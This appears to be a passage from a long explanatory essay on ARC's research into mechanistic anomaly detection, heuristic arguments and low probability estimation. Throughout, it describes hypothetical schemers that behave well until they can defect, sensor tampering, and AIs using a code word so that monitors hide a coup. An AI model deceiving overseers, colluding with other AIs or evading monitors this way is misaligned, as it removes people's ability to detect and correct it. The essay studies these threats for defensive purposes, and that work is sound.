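Sensors also make mistakes. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor wrongly reports one 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then wrong in 0.01% of the examples without a diamond, or 0.005% of all examples. An explanation that only has to cover 99.9% of the behaviour can therefore include the assumption that the two sensors are never wrong at the same time. This assumption holds on almost all of the trusted set, but it fails when an AI makes both sensors report a diamond that isn't there. Xu wanted the detector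 to look for this mismatch.

The detector has to judge a single input, but correlation is a property of many examples. Xu addressed this by treating "both sensors report a diamond" as one fact about the new input and asking whether it holds for the normal reason.

### Explaining each sensor separately

So far this would still flag a new defence, since an explanation based on quiet nights can leave out walls as easily as it leaves out tampering. The solution in ARC's appendix is an extra constraint, which works as follows:

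1. Consider every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the joint reading, meaning both sensors reporting a diamond, on the trusted set.
2. Keep only those that also account for the camera's reading and the scale's reading, taken separately, on the new input.
3. Among these, find the one that explains least of the joint reading on the new input, and use that amount as the score.

Xu illustrated this with five levers. All were off during training, when there were no robbers, and now a robber is coming. Pulling levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the camera show a diamond, and lever 5 makes the scale register one. Each pull costs a dollar, so a system that searches for the cheapest plan with good readings will pull levers 4 and 5.

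If the AI builds a wall, a sub-explanation that accounts for the camera's reading must include the wall stopping the robber and the diamond therefore staying in the vault. To account for the trusted set, it must also include the fact that a diamond in the vault makes both sensors report one. Together these imply that both sensors report a diamond now, so every permitted sub-explanation also explains the joint reading. The plan therefore passes, even though the AI has never built a wall before.

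The sub-explanation must include lever 4's effect on the camera and lever 5's effect on the scale, but it can leave out the two effects occurring together, because that combination contributed nothing to the trusted set. It then explains each reading separately but not the joint reading, so the detector flags the plan.

This puzzled Filan, because if the camera reports a diamond and the scale reports a diamond, then obviously both do. Xu agreed that it sounds absurd, but he hoped that explanations need not include every logical consequence of what they contain. In the simple kind of explanation ARC was studying, averages and correlations are separate terms, so one can keep the terms for each sensor and drop the term that connects them. The algorithm depends on being able to drop that term. If the eventual definition of an explanation requires including the obvious conclusion, levers 4 and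 5 will pass.

Filan also pointed out that tampering can have a common cause. If a very capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, its intention explains both readings. Xu answered that an explanation has to be detailed enough to show how the AI's action works, and that the action must still interfere with each sensor. He found this area confusing, but thought it was simpler for a system that makes predictions but doesn't choose actions.

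The test has a related problem if the sensors share equipment. Suppose a computer combines the signals from the camera and the scale into a single message, "diamond present", and both displays depend on that message. If we trace the two displays back, the first cause they share is the message, not the diamond. An AI that forged the message could then pass the test, just as an AI that built a wall would. The sensors therefore have to be separate all the way from the diamond to the final reading.

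An AI that does its job well might also improve the sensors, for example by keeping human guards healthy and alert. Filan asked whether the detector would flag this too. Xu's fallback was to have people make the upgrades. If they add a sixth camera to the existing five, the AI will ignore it at first. They can then use the five old cameras to check that all is well, and collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth. Replacing every camera at once would be dangerous, because people might have no sensor left that they understood. Xu hadn't worked this out in detail and considered it mostly outside the scope of the research.

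### Carrying out half of a plan

Matolcsi also described a later proposal, which he thought had grown out of ARC's two-sensor idea. It relies on half-finished tampering's tendency to produce inconsistent readings. If an AI completes only half of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the sensors will show that it is gone. If the AI completes only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault.

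The detector would use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show after various parts of a plan, without anyone carrying those parts out. It would flag the plan if any part led to inconsistent readings. Without lever 2, the honest plan builds no wall and the robber takes the diamond, but the readings are consistent because neither sensor reports a diamond. Without lever 5, the tampering plan produces conflicting readings, since one sensor shows a diamond and the other registers no weight.

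This test doesn't compare the plan with earlier ones, so it doesn't matter how novel an honest defence is. Redwood Research tried a related idea on language models in 2023. Matolcsi called the proposal clever and thought it might be useful in some cases, but he raised four objections.

The most basic problem is that nobody knows how to do it. If the AI wrote its plans in English, researchers could delete sentences. But a powerful system's plans may be in a form that people can't read, and then it isn't clear what counts as a part. Researchers could still delete pieces fairly arbitrarily, or add noise to the activations (sometimes called getting the AI drunk), and watch for signs of deception. Matolcsi considered such experiments very promising, but they don't require ARC's explanations. ARC hoped that explanations would provide a more principled way to remove parts of the reasons why a plan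 works. As far as he knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how.

The second objection is that a plan with a hundred steps has about 10³⁰ subsets of its steps, far too many to check. Matolcsi wasn't very worried, because he expected some efficient search to work. Simple cases support him. If the detector drops each step at random with a probability of one half, it will keep exactly one of levers 4 and 5 in half of its attempts, so ten attempts will expose the tampering 99.9% of the time. An AI that prepared several independent ways to fool each sensor would be harder to catch.

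Delegation is a more serious problem. An AI could hire people to tamper with the sensors, or build another AI to do it. If the detector removes half of the steps involved in hiring people, they will probably either do the whole job or not turn up. All the sensors show a diamond in the first case and none do in the second, so the readings are consistent either way.

One possible remedy is to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The full explanation should say that the hired people will tamper with one camera and also with the other, and removing either statement would make the readings inconsistent again. Matolcsi doubted that explanations would contain this much detail, because people usually explain what others do by their goals. Shoppers, for example, expect to find food because competent staff have the job of stocking the shelves, even if they don't know where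 the food comes from. Similarly, an explanation might say only that the AI hired competent people to make sure the cameras showed a diamond, which describes honest guards as well as forgers. He was also unsure what would happen if a background fact, such as the constancy of gravity, were removed from the explanation of an honest plan. The readings might become inconsistent for no good reason.

Christiano had discussed delegated tampering in the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms. He thought examples like this were a poor reason to reject an approach early, since separate tactics can often deal with them. For instance, developers could watch closely for signs that an AI is creating or recruiting agents. If those agents have to tamper deliberately, there must be some efficient way to recognise what they are doing. But he agreed that a complete solution would eventually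 have to cover delegation.

Matolcsi's last objection concerns a robber who also tampers with sensors. An honest AI locks the vault and guards both cameras. If the detector leaves out the lock and the guard on one camera, the robber takes the diamond and puts a picture in front of the unguarded camera, while the guarded camera shows an empty vault. The readings are inconsistent, so the detector flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The two-sensor algorithm seems less vulnerable because it examines how the readings come about under the complete plan, in which the robber never reaches a camera. Matolcsi considered the problem somewhat serious, but he was more worried that nobody knew how to implement any of this.

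Xu told Filan in 2023 that mechanistic anomaly detection most likely wouldn't work at all. If it did work for familiar situations, though, he expected it to work for new ones too, because there seemed to be many approaches to try. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced that he was running the organisation again, Christiano still hoped to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. In a reply to a reader, he called this the main philosophically tangled part of the plan and said his ideas about why it should work were "far from a complete story". ARC hadn't spent much time on it recently, because he expected the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

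## A model that behaves well until it can safely defect

A detector that can't tell a new defence from sensor tampering may still catch deceptive alignment. ARC's example is a model that learns to predict videos but whose actual goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After release it gives deliberately wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion, which it expects to lead to more paperclips.

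The same parts of the network are active in both periods, so the detector can't just look for a part that was inactive during training. ARC hoped to detect the rebellion by a change in what makes the outputs vary. In training, the model's predictions vary between videos because its beliefs vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, its predictions depend on what would help the robots, and the decision to be honest may vary too.

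### A check that always returned true

On AXRP, Daniel Filan described a simpler schemer (another name for a deceptively aligned model). Whenever it makes a decision, it goes through the same plan, which is to play nice on each day before day 50 and take over on day 50. It then checks the date and follows the plan for that day. Filan wasn't sure that day 50 would count as an anomaly, since the model would be following the same plan as always.

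Xu imagined a model that is trained until day 40 and used until day 60. Someone who can read the model's computation has to explain why it never killed anyone in training. The model first checks whether the day is earlier than 50, and if the check fails, it kills everyone. The explanation must therefore include the claim that the check always passed. Xu called this claim a lemma, an intermediate claim that the argument depends on. On day 50 the lemma is false, so the explanation no longer applies.

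The detector raises an alarm because a value that was constant on the trusted set has changed. It does so regardless of what the model does when the check fails, even if that action is harmless.

In symbols, let *c*(*x*) be 1 before day 50 and 0 afterwards, let *g*(*x*) be the helpful output, and let *b*(*x*) be the harmful one. The model outputs

*c*(*x*)*g*(*x*) + (1 − *c*(*x*))*b*(*x*).

On the trusted set *c* is always 1, so an explanation that replaces *c* with the constant 1 predicts *g*(*x*) and is right every time. On day 50 the explanation still predicts *g*(*x*), but the model outputs *b*(*x*).

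Christiano used the same replacement to answer Vikrant Varma, who commented on ARC's 2022 post. Varma imagined a model that had read the post and reasoned deceptively throughout training. Its deceptive reasoning would help cause its outputs on the trusted set, so it would be part of the normal explanation. Christiano supposed that the model decides each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers, and always decides to tell the truth in training. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain everything on the trusted set, but it can't explain the first lie. ARC's algorithm needs only one such sub-explanation to raise an alarm.

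Mechanistic anomaly detection would also work for the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Testers can't find the primes, but they don't need to, because whoever triggers the behaviour must supply them. The model's check for the primes then gives a result it never gave on the trusted set.

### Constants that change for innocent reasons

Many harmless values are also constant in training. Xu's example of a model that processes a date in 2024 for the first time has the same form as the day-50 check. Filan pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023. No users had said this in its training, and Filan thought such a change affects much of what a model does, so developers can't solve the problem by exempting the part of the network that handles dates.

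*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests looking for outliers only in features that help explain why the model performs well on the trusted data. A feature might be the product of three activations. Ordinary outlier detection gives every direction in activation space equal weight, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. Ignoring the unimportant directions should remove many false alarms, but not the ones about the year, because answering some questions well depends on the year.

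Developers could also add trusted examples with many different dates. The year would then vary, and a model waiting for day 50 might reveal itself during testing. But a more capable schemer would probably check whether it was being tested. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated. If a model tracks whether it is being tested and its trusted set consists entirely of tests, the tracked value will change on release even if the model is harmless, and it may change in every conversation. To prevent these false alarms, developers would need trusted examples from real use, which they can collect only after releasing the model to somebody.

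### A million clean examples

False alarms are easier to limit when new cases come from the same source as the trusted set. Xu estimated that a million trusted examples would give about one false alarm per million cases. If a model defects at random in one case in a billion, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the million examples contains a defection.

Over a billion uses, the developers can expect about a thousand false alarms and one defection, which is few enough cases for people to review with some care. With ten million trusted examples, the same estimate gives about a hundred false alarms.

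These figures depend on new cases coming from the same distribution as the examples from the first 40 days. Cases from day 50 don't, and a model that chooses when to defect will probably choose a time unlike its training. The detector can still catch the defection, since the check still changes. But the developers lose their limit on false alarms, because harmless events that never happened in the first 40 days may be common by day 50.

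### After the alarm

If people confirm that a flagged output was a defection, they can retrain the model with a negative reward for it. To also prevent the harm a defection would cause, they have to hold back each output until the detector has checked it.

ARC acknowledged that even a brief shutdown can do too much harm, for example if the model is defending a country's computer networks against an attack. Jenner suggested that if even a detailed audit can't settle whether suspicious activity is harmful, it should be treated as harmful and the model trained to avoid it. This is safer, but it also discourages the model from doing useful things that people don't understand.

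In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. A powerful model of this kind would have an incentive to stop people from detecting the problem and regaining control. Developers who repeatedly retrain a model on the cases a detector flags may therefore end up with one that defects in ways the detector misses.

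### The same reason all along

Xu's estimate of false alarms also assumes that a detector can recognise when a model is doing something new. Filan questioned this with the example of a coup attempt in Russia that had recently ended after about a day. An AI journalist might have nothing similar among its million trusted examples. If the detector flags its response, the AI can't report the news, but a detector that lets unfamiliar responses through may also let through a defection.

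Xu answered that the journalist can probably use its ordinary methods, such as describing what its cameras show. He wouldn't want an alarm for that, but would want one if the AI began making things up, or pretended out of loyalty to Russia that the coup had never happened. Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI in charge of the Russian military that has to decide what to do about a rebellion in its own army, which it has never had to think about. Its reasoning is the same as before only at a very general level. At that level, a schemer's reasoning never changes either, because it always follows the same plan of waiting until it can take over and then doing so.

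David Matolcsi made the same objection in 2025. If developers define a model's usual reasons narrowly, new situations may cause many false alarms. If they define those reasons broadly, a schemer that betrays them is still acting for its usual reason, because it always does whatever helps it gain power in the long term, which in training meant behaving well. Matolcsi accepted that there might be a workable definition between these extremes, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

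Jenner had considered this problem a year earlier and argued that "the AI is pursuing its own goals" isn't a good enough explanation, because it doesn't explain why the AI thinks one output will serve those goals better than another. During an attempted takeover, part of the reason is that the AI now believes it can succeed, which it never believed in training. Jenner hoped that any sufficiently good explanation would have to mention this belief.

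A numerical example shows why this might work. Suppose a schemer estimates its chance of success before every action and attempts a takeover only if the estimate is above 90%. In training, the estimates vary between 0 and 5%, so the comparison with 90% always gives the same result. A sub-explanation can replace that comparison with a constant, just as it can replace the day-50 check, but it fails the first time an estimate goes above 90%. A defection can therefore be anomalous even if the model's goal and its general method of pursuing it never changed.

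But honest models make comparisons like this too. A medical assistant may compare a patient's symptoms with a threshold for calling an ambulance. If no patient in the trusted data was seriously ill, this comparison also had the same result every time, and the first emergency will set off an alarm. Jenner's answer requires explanations detailed enough to distinguish waiting from attacking, and these will also distinguish routine care from an emergency. Developers who accept his answer are in effect choosing Matolcsi's narrow definition, with its false alarms.

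The drawback may be smaller if the detector examines only one kind of decision. In another of Jenner's examples, developers use AIs to monitor other AIs, and all the AIs would secretly like to stage a coup. The developers stage fake coups and train the monitors to report them. This works until the AIs find a code word that only an AI would know. They use it to tell a monitor that the coup is real, and the monitor then reports that everything is fine.

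A detector can examine what caused the monitor to report that nothing was wrong. In the trusted cases, the monitor reported this because it had found no problem, whereas during a real coup an important part of the reason is that it recognised the code word. The detector has to explain only the monitor's verdicts, so it probably encounters fewer harmless novelties than if it examined everything the AIs did.

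Jenner pointed out that the AIs in these trusted examples are already scheming, and only the attempt to do harm is new. He found this scary, and thought developers shouldn't rely on the detector alone unless they were highly confident in it.

### Whether the trusted examples are clean

Matolcsi suggested that a schemer might carry out small acts of subversion during training that nobody notices, so a later betrayal would have some precedent. He thought it was probably impossible to collect a trusted set that was both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour. A more varied set produces fewer false alarms, but somebody has to be sure that every added example is clean.

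ARC's ε gives some protection, because the algorithm can leave rare kinds of sabotage out of the normal explanation. But to choose ε well, developers have to bound how much misbehaviour they have missed. Researchers have since measured how contaminated trusted data affects detectors in networks with planted backdoors.

Reviewers can also contaminate the set. If they mistakenly add a harmful mechanism to Xu's white list, the model can use it again without setting off an alarm.

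On AXRP, Xu asked how anyone could know that the clean set was clean if an AI had always been trying to make it look as though there was a diamond. He suggested starting with a network whose weights are still random. It can't carry out a coherent plan to hack the sensors, so if they show a diamond, there is one. Developers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason when a trained model chooses the actions. Xu said this was complicated and he didn't quite know how it would work. One problem is that a random network can't protect the diamond, so it provides no examples of an AI stopping a robber.

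### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, in which developers have a model they trust, *T*. It gives good answers but is very slow, because it reasons at length first. The developers train a faster model, *U*, to give the same answers. They worry that *U* is a schemer that will stop giving those answers once it knows that training is over.

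In this setting, if the task is to answer yes or no, an anomaly can be defined as any input *x* for which *U*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). Nobody has to decide what a mechanism is or when two mechanisms are the same. The definition also settles whether a new situation is an anomaly. If *U* defends the diamond in a way nobody has seen before, and *T* would have done the same, there is no anomaly.

Running *T* every time would identify every disagreement but remove the advantage of a faster model. Spot checks use less compute, but developers who run *T* on a random one in a thousand of *U*'s outputs will miss 99.9% of defections. Safe distillation requires a way to detect disagreements in roughly the time *U* takes to answer.

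This might be possible because *U* learned to solve the same problems as *T*, so its activations may contain enough information to predict *T*'s answer. ARC's plan was to find an explanation of why the two models agree on the training data, then use it with *U*'s activations on a new input to estimate *T*'s answer. If the estimate differs from *U*'s answer, developers can use the estimate instead, whereas anomaly detection can only reject *U*'s answer.

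Matolcsi said it was always unclear to him how ARC would use *T*. The vague idea was to find parts of *U* that play equivalent roles to parts of *T*, and use them to predict *T*'s answer. He thought this was clearly infeasible in the worst case. For example, *U* might be a very good chess program and *T* might be minimax, an algorithm that would find the best move by working through every possible continuation of the game, but would take impossibly long. The two often choose the same move, yet Matolcsi couldn't imagine matching a neural network's activations with parts of an exhaustive search. Without such a match, he didn't see how to explain why they agree or how to detect *U* playing badly on purpose.

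Matolcsi was no more hopeful about realistic cases. *U* might answer after a single pass through its network, while *T* writes out a long chain of reasoning. If they can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about websites and human behaviour. He concluded that having *T* makes the question clearer but doesn't help much in answering it.

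Christiano is more optimistic about chess in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, and his approach doesn't involve matching a network to minimax. ARC expects it could eventually explain how a chess-playing network works well enough to estimate its chance of winning from a given position, with less computation than playing many games. The explanation would include the mechanisms by which trying makes a win more likely, so the estimate would be lower in games where the network had decided to play badly, even though the explanation would never state that the network wasn't trying. ARC can't yet explain even very small networks this thoroughly.

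Christiano would treat an attempted takeover in the same way. Developers would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. This fails if the takeover is so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. He suggested asking instead about a large investigation, with all the AI shut down, at the most damning moment. He thought that answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but was still "far from bulletproof".

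All these versions still require developers to provide a specification, whether that is a trusted model, the rules of chess, or a description of what an investigator would consider horribly wrong. This is less demanding than an acceptability predicate because it concerns answers and outcomes, so nobody has to define acceptable reasoning. Developers can also use a specification that is far too slow for everyday use.

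The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough. An ARC researcher lists "something to align to" as a necessary part of the plan, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the plan and lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional.

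The specification also limits what a detector can find. If *T* can't recognise forged accounts even after reasoning for a long time, it will approve them. A fast model that detects the forgery but approves the accounts anyway agrees with *T*, so by definition there is no anomaly.

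## The Alignment Research Center's search for a definition of explanation, 2022 to 2026

ARC's detectors for the vault and for the schemer all need an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and in 2022 ARC couldn't say exactly what an explanation was. The plan in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had three steps:

1. Define "explanation" precisely enough for a computer to check one.
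2. Find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to distinguish, for example, a person standing in front of a camera from a picture of a person.
3. Test whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the test within six months. It was more worried about finding the explanations, because it had no simple argument that this was possible for a large model.

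ARC hoped that a precise definition would turn the problem into a search, much like training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. If an explanation of one of its behaviours needs no more numbers than that, a computer might build the explanation while it trains the model, adjusting both together. ARC itself raised a counterexample from the Game of Life, whose rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in the game may require describing a pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC answered that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC considered this plausible but had no proof.

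### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

ARC's candidate definition of an explanation was the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that assumes quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed it as a less strict counterpart to mathematical proof. Proving something about a large network would require ruling out every possible coincidence among its weights. A heuristic argument accounts only for the connections found so far, and anyone who finds another can revise it.

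A small example uses ReLU, a function that many networks apply to their activations. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose *x* comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ReLU(*x*) is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and by symmetry ReLU(−*x*) has the same average. Someone who knows only these averages should guess that the product of ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) averages 0.399 × 0.399, or about 0.159.

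But both quantities depend on the same *x*. *x* and −*x* can't both be positive, so one of the two factors is always 0, and so is the product. Pointing out the shared source changes the estimate from 0.159 to 0, which is exactly right.

Mathematicians estimate how many twin primes there are (pairs of primes that differ by 2) by first assuming that "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*, so this assumption gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. They then adjust for known connections between the two events (for instance, if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too), which raises the estimate by about 30%.

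The same method fails badly for primes that differ by 1. It predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. A heuristic argument can therefore assign probability 1 to a false claim, because the probability does not account for connections that nobody has noticed.

To make the idea precise, Christiano and colleagues looked for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. They listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, which estimated how often a logical circuit outputs 1, often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

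Valid arguments could mislead even an ideal estimator, and this weakness matters for safety. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing that their sum is 0. If someone proves that *A* is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. A person or program that chooses which valid arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator in this way. Developers would therefore need to know how a search had selected its arguments as well as whether the arguments were valid.

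### Carrying correlations through a network

Applying heuristic arguments to a network requires tracking connections from layer to layer. The simplest way is to track covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. For *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(−*x*), the covariance is 0 − 0.159 = −0.159.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and we want its average output. The mean of *a* + *b* is 0.798. The variances of *a* and *b* are both 0.341, so their sum would have a variance of 0.682 if they were independent. Adding twice their covariance, which is negative, reduces this to 0.363.

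If we pretend that *a* + *b* follows a bell curve with this mean and variance, the neuron's average output comes to 0.153. The true average is 0.167, and the same calculation without the covariance gives 0.238, so including the covariance removes about four fifths of the error. The rest comes from the bell curve, which allows *a* + *b* to be negative although it never is.

Covariance propagation repeats this for the whole network. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs. Multiplying by a layer's weights gives exact new means and covariances, and the bell-curve approximation then gives the effect of a function such as ReLU. For greater accuracy, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

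ARC's two-sensor test requires dropping the connection between two readings, which can be done in a list of means and covariances by deleting their covariance. But such a list describes averages over many inputs, so ARC still needed a way to decide whether it covered a particular output.

### A rival definition: swapping activations

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a different approach, called causal scrubbing, in December 2022. An explanation in this approach is a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. Researchers test the hypothesis by running the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with activations from other inputs. They make only the replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and measure how much of the network's performance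 remains.

For example, the hypothesis might be that a group of activations in the vault's predictor matters only because it represents whether the door is locked. Researchers could then replace those activations with ones from any other scene with a locked door, even if everything else in that scene is different. If the predictions get worse, the group must carry some other information that the predictor uses.

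Researchers can apply causal scrubbing to real networks, whereas ARC's estimator doesn't exist yet. They could also use it as a detector, by finding a hypothesis whose replacements largely preserve the network's output on the trusted set and raising an alarm if those replacements change the output on a new input. But somebody has to propose the hypothesis, and a false one can pass if two of its mistakes cancel out. The test also relies on a sample of inputs, and ARC wanted to work out a network's behaviour from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

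Interpretability research hadn't supplied the missing definition by 2025 either. In the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee Sharkey and colleagues argued that current tools find active features, not mechanisms. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something, such as a diamond or a camera. Both features might be active whether a camera films a real diamond or plays back a recording of one. A detector that only lists active features could miss the difference, which lies in how one feature leads to another.

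### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's plan also assumes that there is always an explanation to find. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians often believe unproved statements. ARC took up his "no-coincidence principle", which holds that if something very unlikely turns out to be true, there is a reason for it.

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a reversible circuit, which maps each string of *N* bits to a distinct *N*-bit output. A random circuit should behave roughly like a random shuffle of all 2ᴺ strings, so the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or 1 in 40,320 for three bits. If a long circuit leaves every string unchanged, one would look for a reason, such as the second half undoing the first.

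The principle would be trivial if an explanation could be any length. Checking every input would always "explain" why a circuit outputs 1 on all of them, but each step of the check would look like a coincidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the behaviour, minus the explanation's length. They considered this exact formula unreasonable, because some steps are more surprising than others, but thought a more sophisticated one might work.

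ARC can't prove the principle, and David Matolcsi, who raised the earlier objections about false positives, considered it dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues at ARC could usually find a simple argument for a famous conjecture, but they couldn't find one for the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of four. The principle more or less committed ARC to believing that the conjecture either was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true.

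Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is much riskier to assume that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have explained by hand most of the patterns they found by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, can also find explanations for the behaviours it produces. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

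### Facts with no explanation inside the model

In the search for explanations, Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model has simply picked up from its data. For example, the language model GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led to it, none of which is inside the network. ARC would have to accept this pattern as an empirical regularity, a fact about the data with no further explanation.

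But if an explanation may include brute facts, it might also include "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to", since this is a regularity in the data too. If the model is a schemer, that regularity is what needs explaining. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which brute facts to allow.

Deciding what to explain raised a similar difficulty. At the time, ARC planned to give its search a limited amount of computation and a score that rewarded explaining the important things first. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned how the two are connected. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model hasn't learned. Without that reward, the search might stop before it reaches the scheming. Matolcsi knew of no score that would avoid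 both outcomes and doubted that one was possible.

Models also rely on things outside themselves. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. ARC proposed that the explanation should contain as much information about such tools as the model does. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with the aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it predicts that it will.

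One of ARC's researchers conceded at the time that no realistic application could avoid the problem of empirical regularities, because realistic models learn from real-world data. He expected the problem to become clearer once researchers had a definition of explanation.

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that in 2025 ARC had been willing to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This worried him too, because "the model tells the truth" might also be accepted that way. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and allows only facts about the data to go unexplained. For example, if a chess network is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, it should be possible to derive that figure from the rules and the two players.

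Christiano relies on simplicity to stop "the model behaves nicely" from counting as a fact about the data. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few numbers. But a statement about what a particular model always does is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for the simplest facts that account for the data wouldn't select it. ARC would learn facts about how tools such as a Python interpreter behave, just as it would for the rest of the data.

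Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. During training, a computer would build one explanation of the whole model, containing about as many numbers as the model has weights. This explanation should help answer any typical question about the model, and any missing details would be worked out when somebody asks. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn. He suggests learning whatever is needed to predict how well the model performs, since that should include anything the model could have learned from the same data.

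These answers settle where to draw the line by requiring the search to explain everything. This prevents it from overlooking scheming, but also means it can't skip anything that is too hard to explain. Christiano accepted that the changes make the programme look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. His argument about simplicity is untested, because ARC would first have to explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond in detail.

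Winer gives another reason for treating the data differently from the model. Developers can learn how often people ask for help with homework or relationships only by counting, and he considers this safe because nothing has shaped those frequencies to deceive anyone. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so he wants to examine the model without relying on samples of its behavior. The distinction is less reassuring if attackers choose the inputs to cause trouble.

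### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC intended to use explanations for low probability estimation as well as anomaly detection. Low probability estimation means calculating how likely a model is to produce a very rare kind of output, without waiting for an example. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests might never trigger the change, but the mechanism that responds to the date is already in the weights.

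The scheme in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a catastrophe detector, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers could build one from a group of language models that investigate each output carefully. They would then train the model to reduce the detector's average result, which is hard to measure because it is extremely close to 0.

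Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure it. Someone who understands the structure can measure each condition separately with about a million samples, or about three million in total, and multiply the results.

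The example also shows that missing a connection between the conditions can make the estimate far too low. If the three conditions always occur together, the chance of all three is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that brings about all three when it tries to take over would create this kind of connection.

Low probability estimation avoids some of the problems of anomaly detection. It doesn't compare new outputs with a trusted set, so an unfamiliar way of stopping a robber isn't suspicious in itself, and ARC doesn't need a test for whether an output occurred for the normal reason. But developers have to specify what counts as a catastrophe, and a clever enough model might fool the detector. ARC hoped that its tools would eventually help with that too.

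In early experiments, Hilton's team used small language models of one to four layers. Methods that examined the models' internals gave better estimates than simple random sampling, but the best methods treated the model as a black box and deliberately sampled inputs likely to produce the rare output. The team then turned to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically.

### Competing with random sampling

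This work led to a new standard for judging explanations. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any kind of network, a "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation of the network if the explanation isn't much longer than the list of weights.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it means. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, and a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, because it treats the tested inputs as typical. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred known results and leaves the estimate for every other input at 0. The mechanistic estimate would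 rise to 1 only if the explanation included a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

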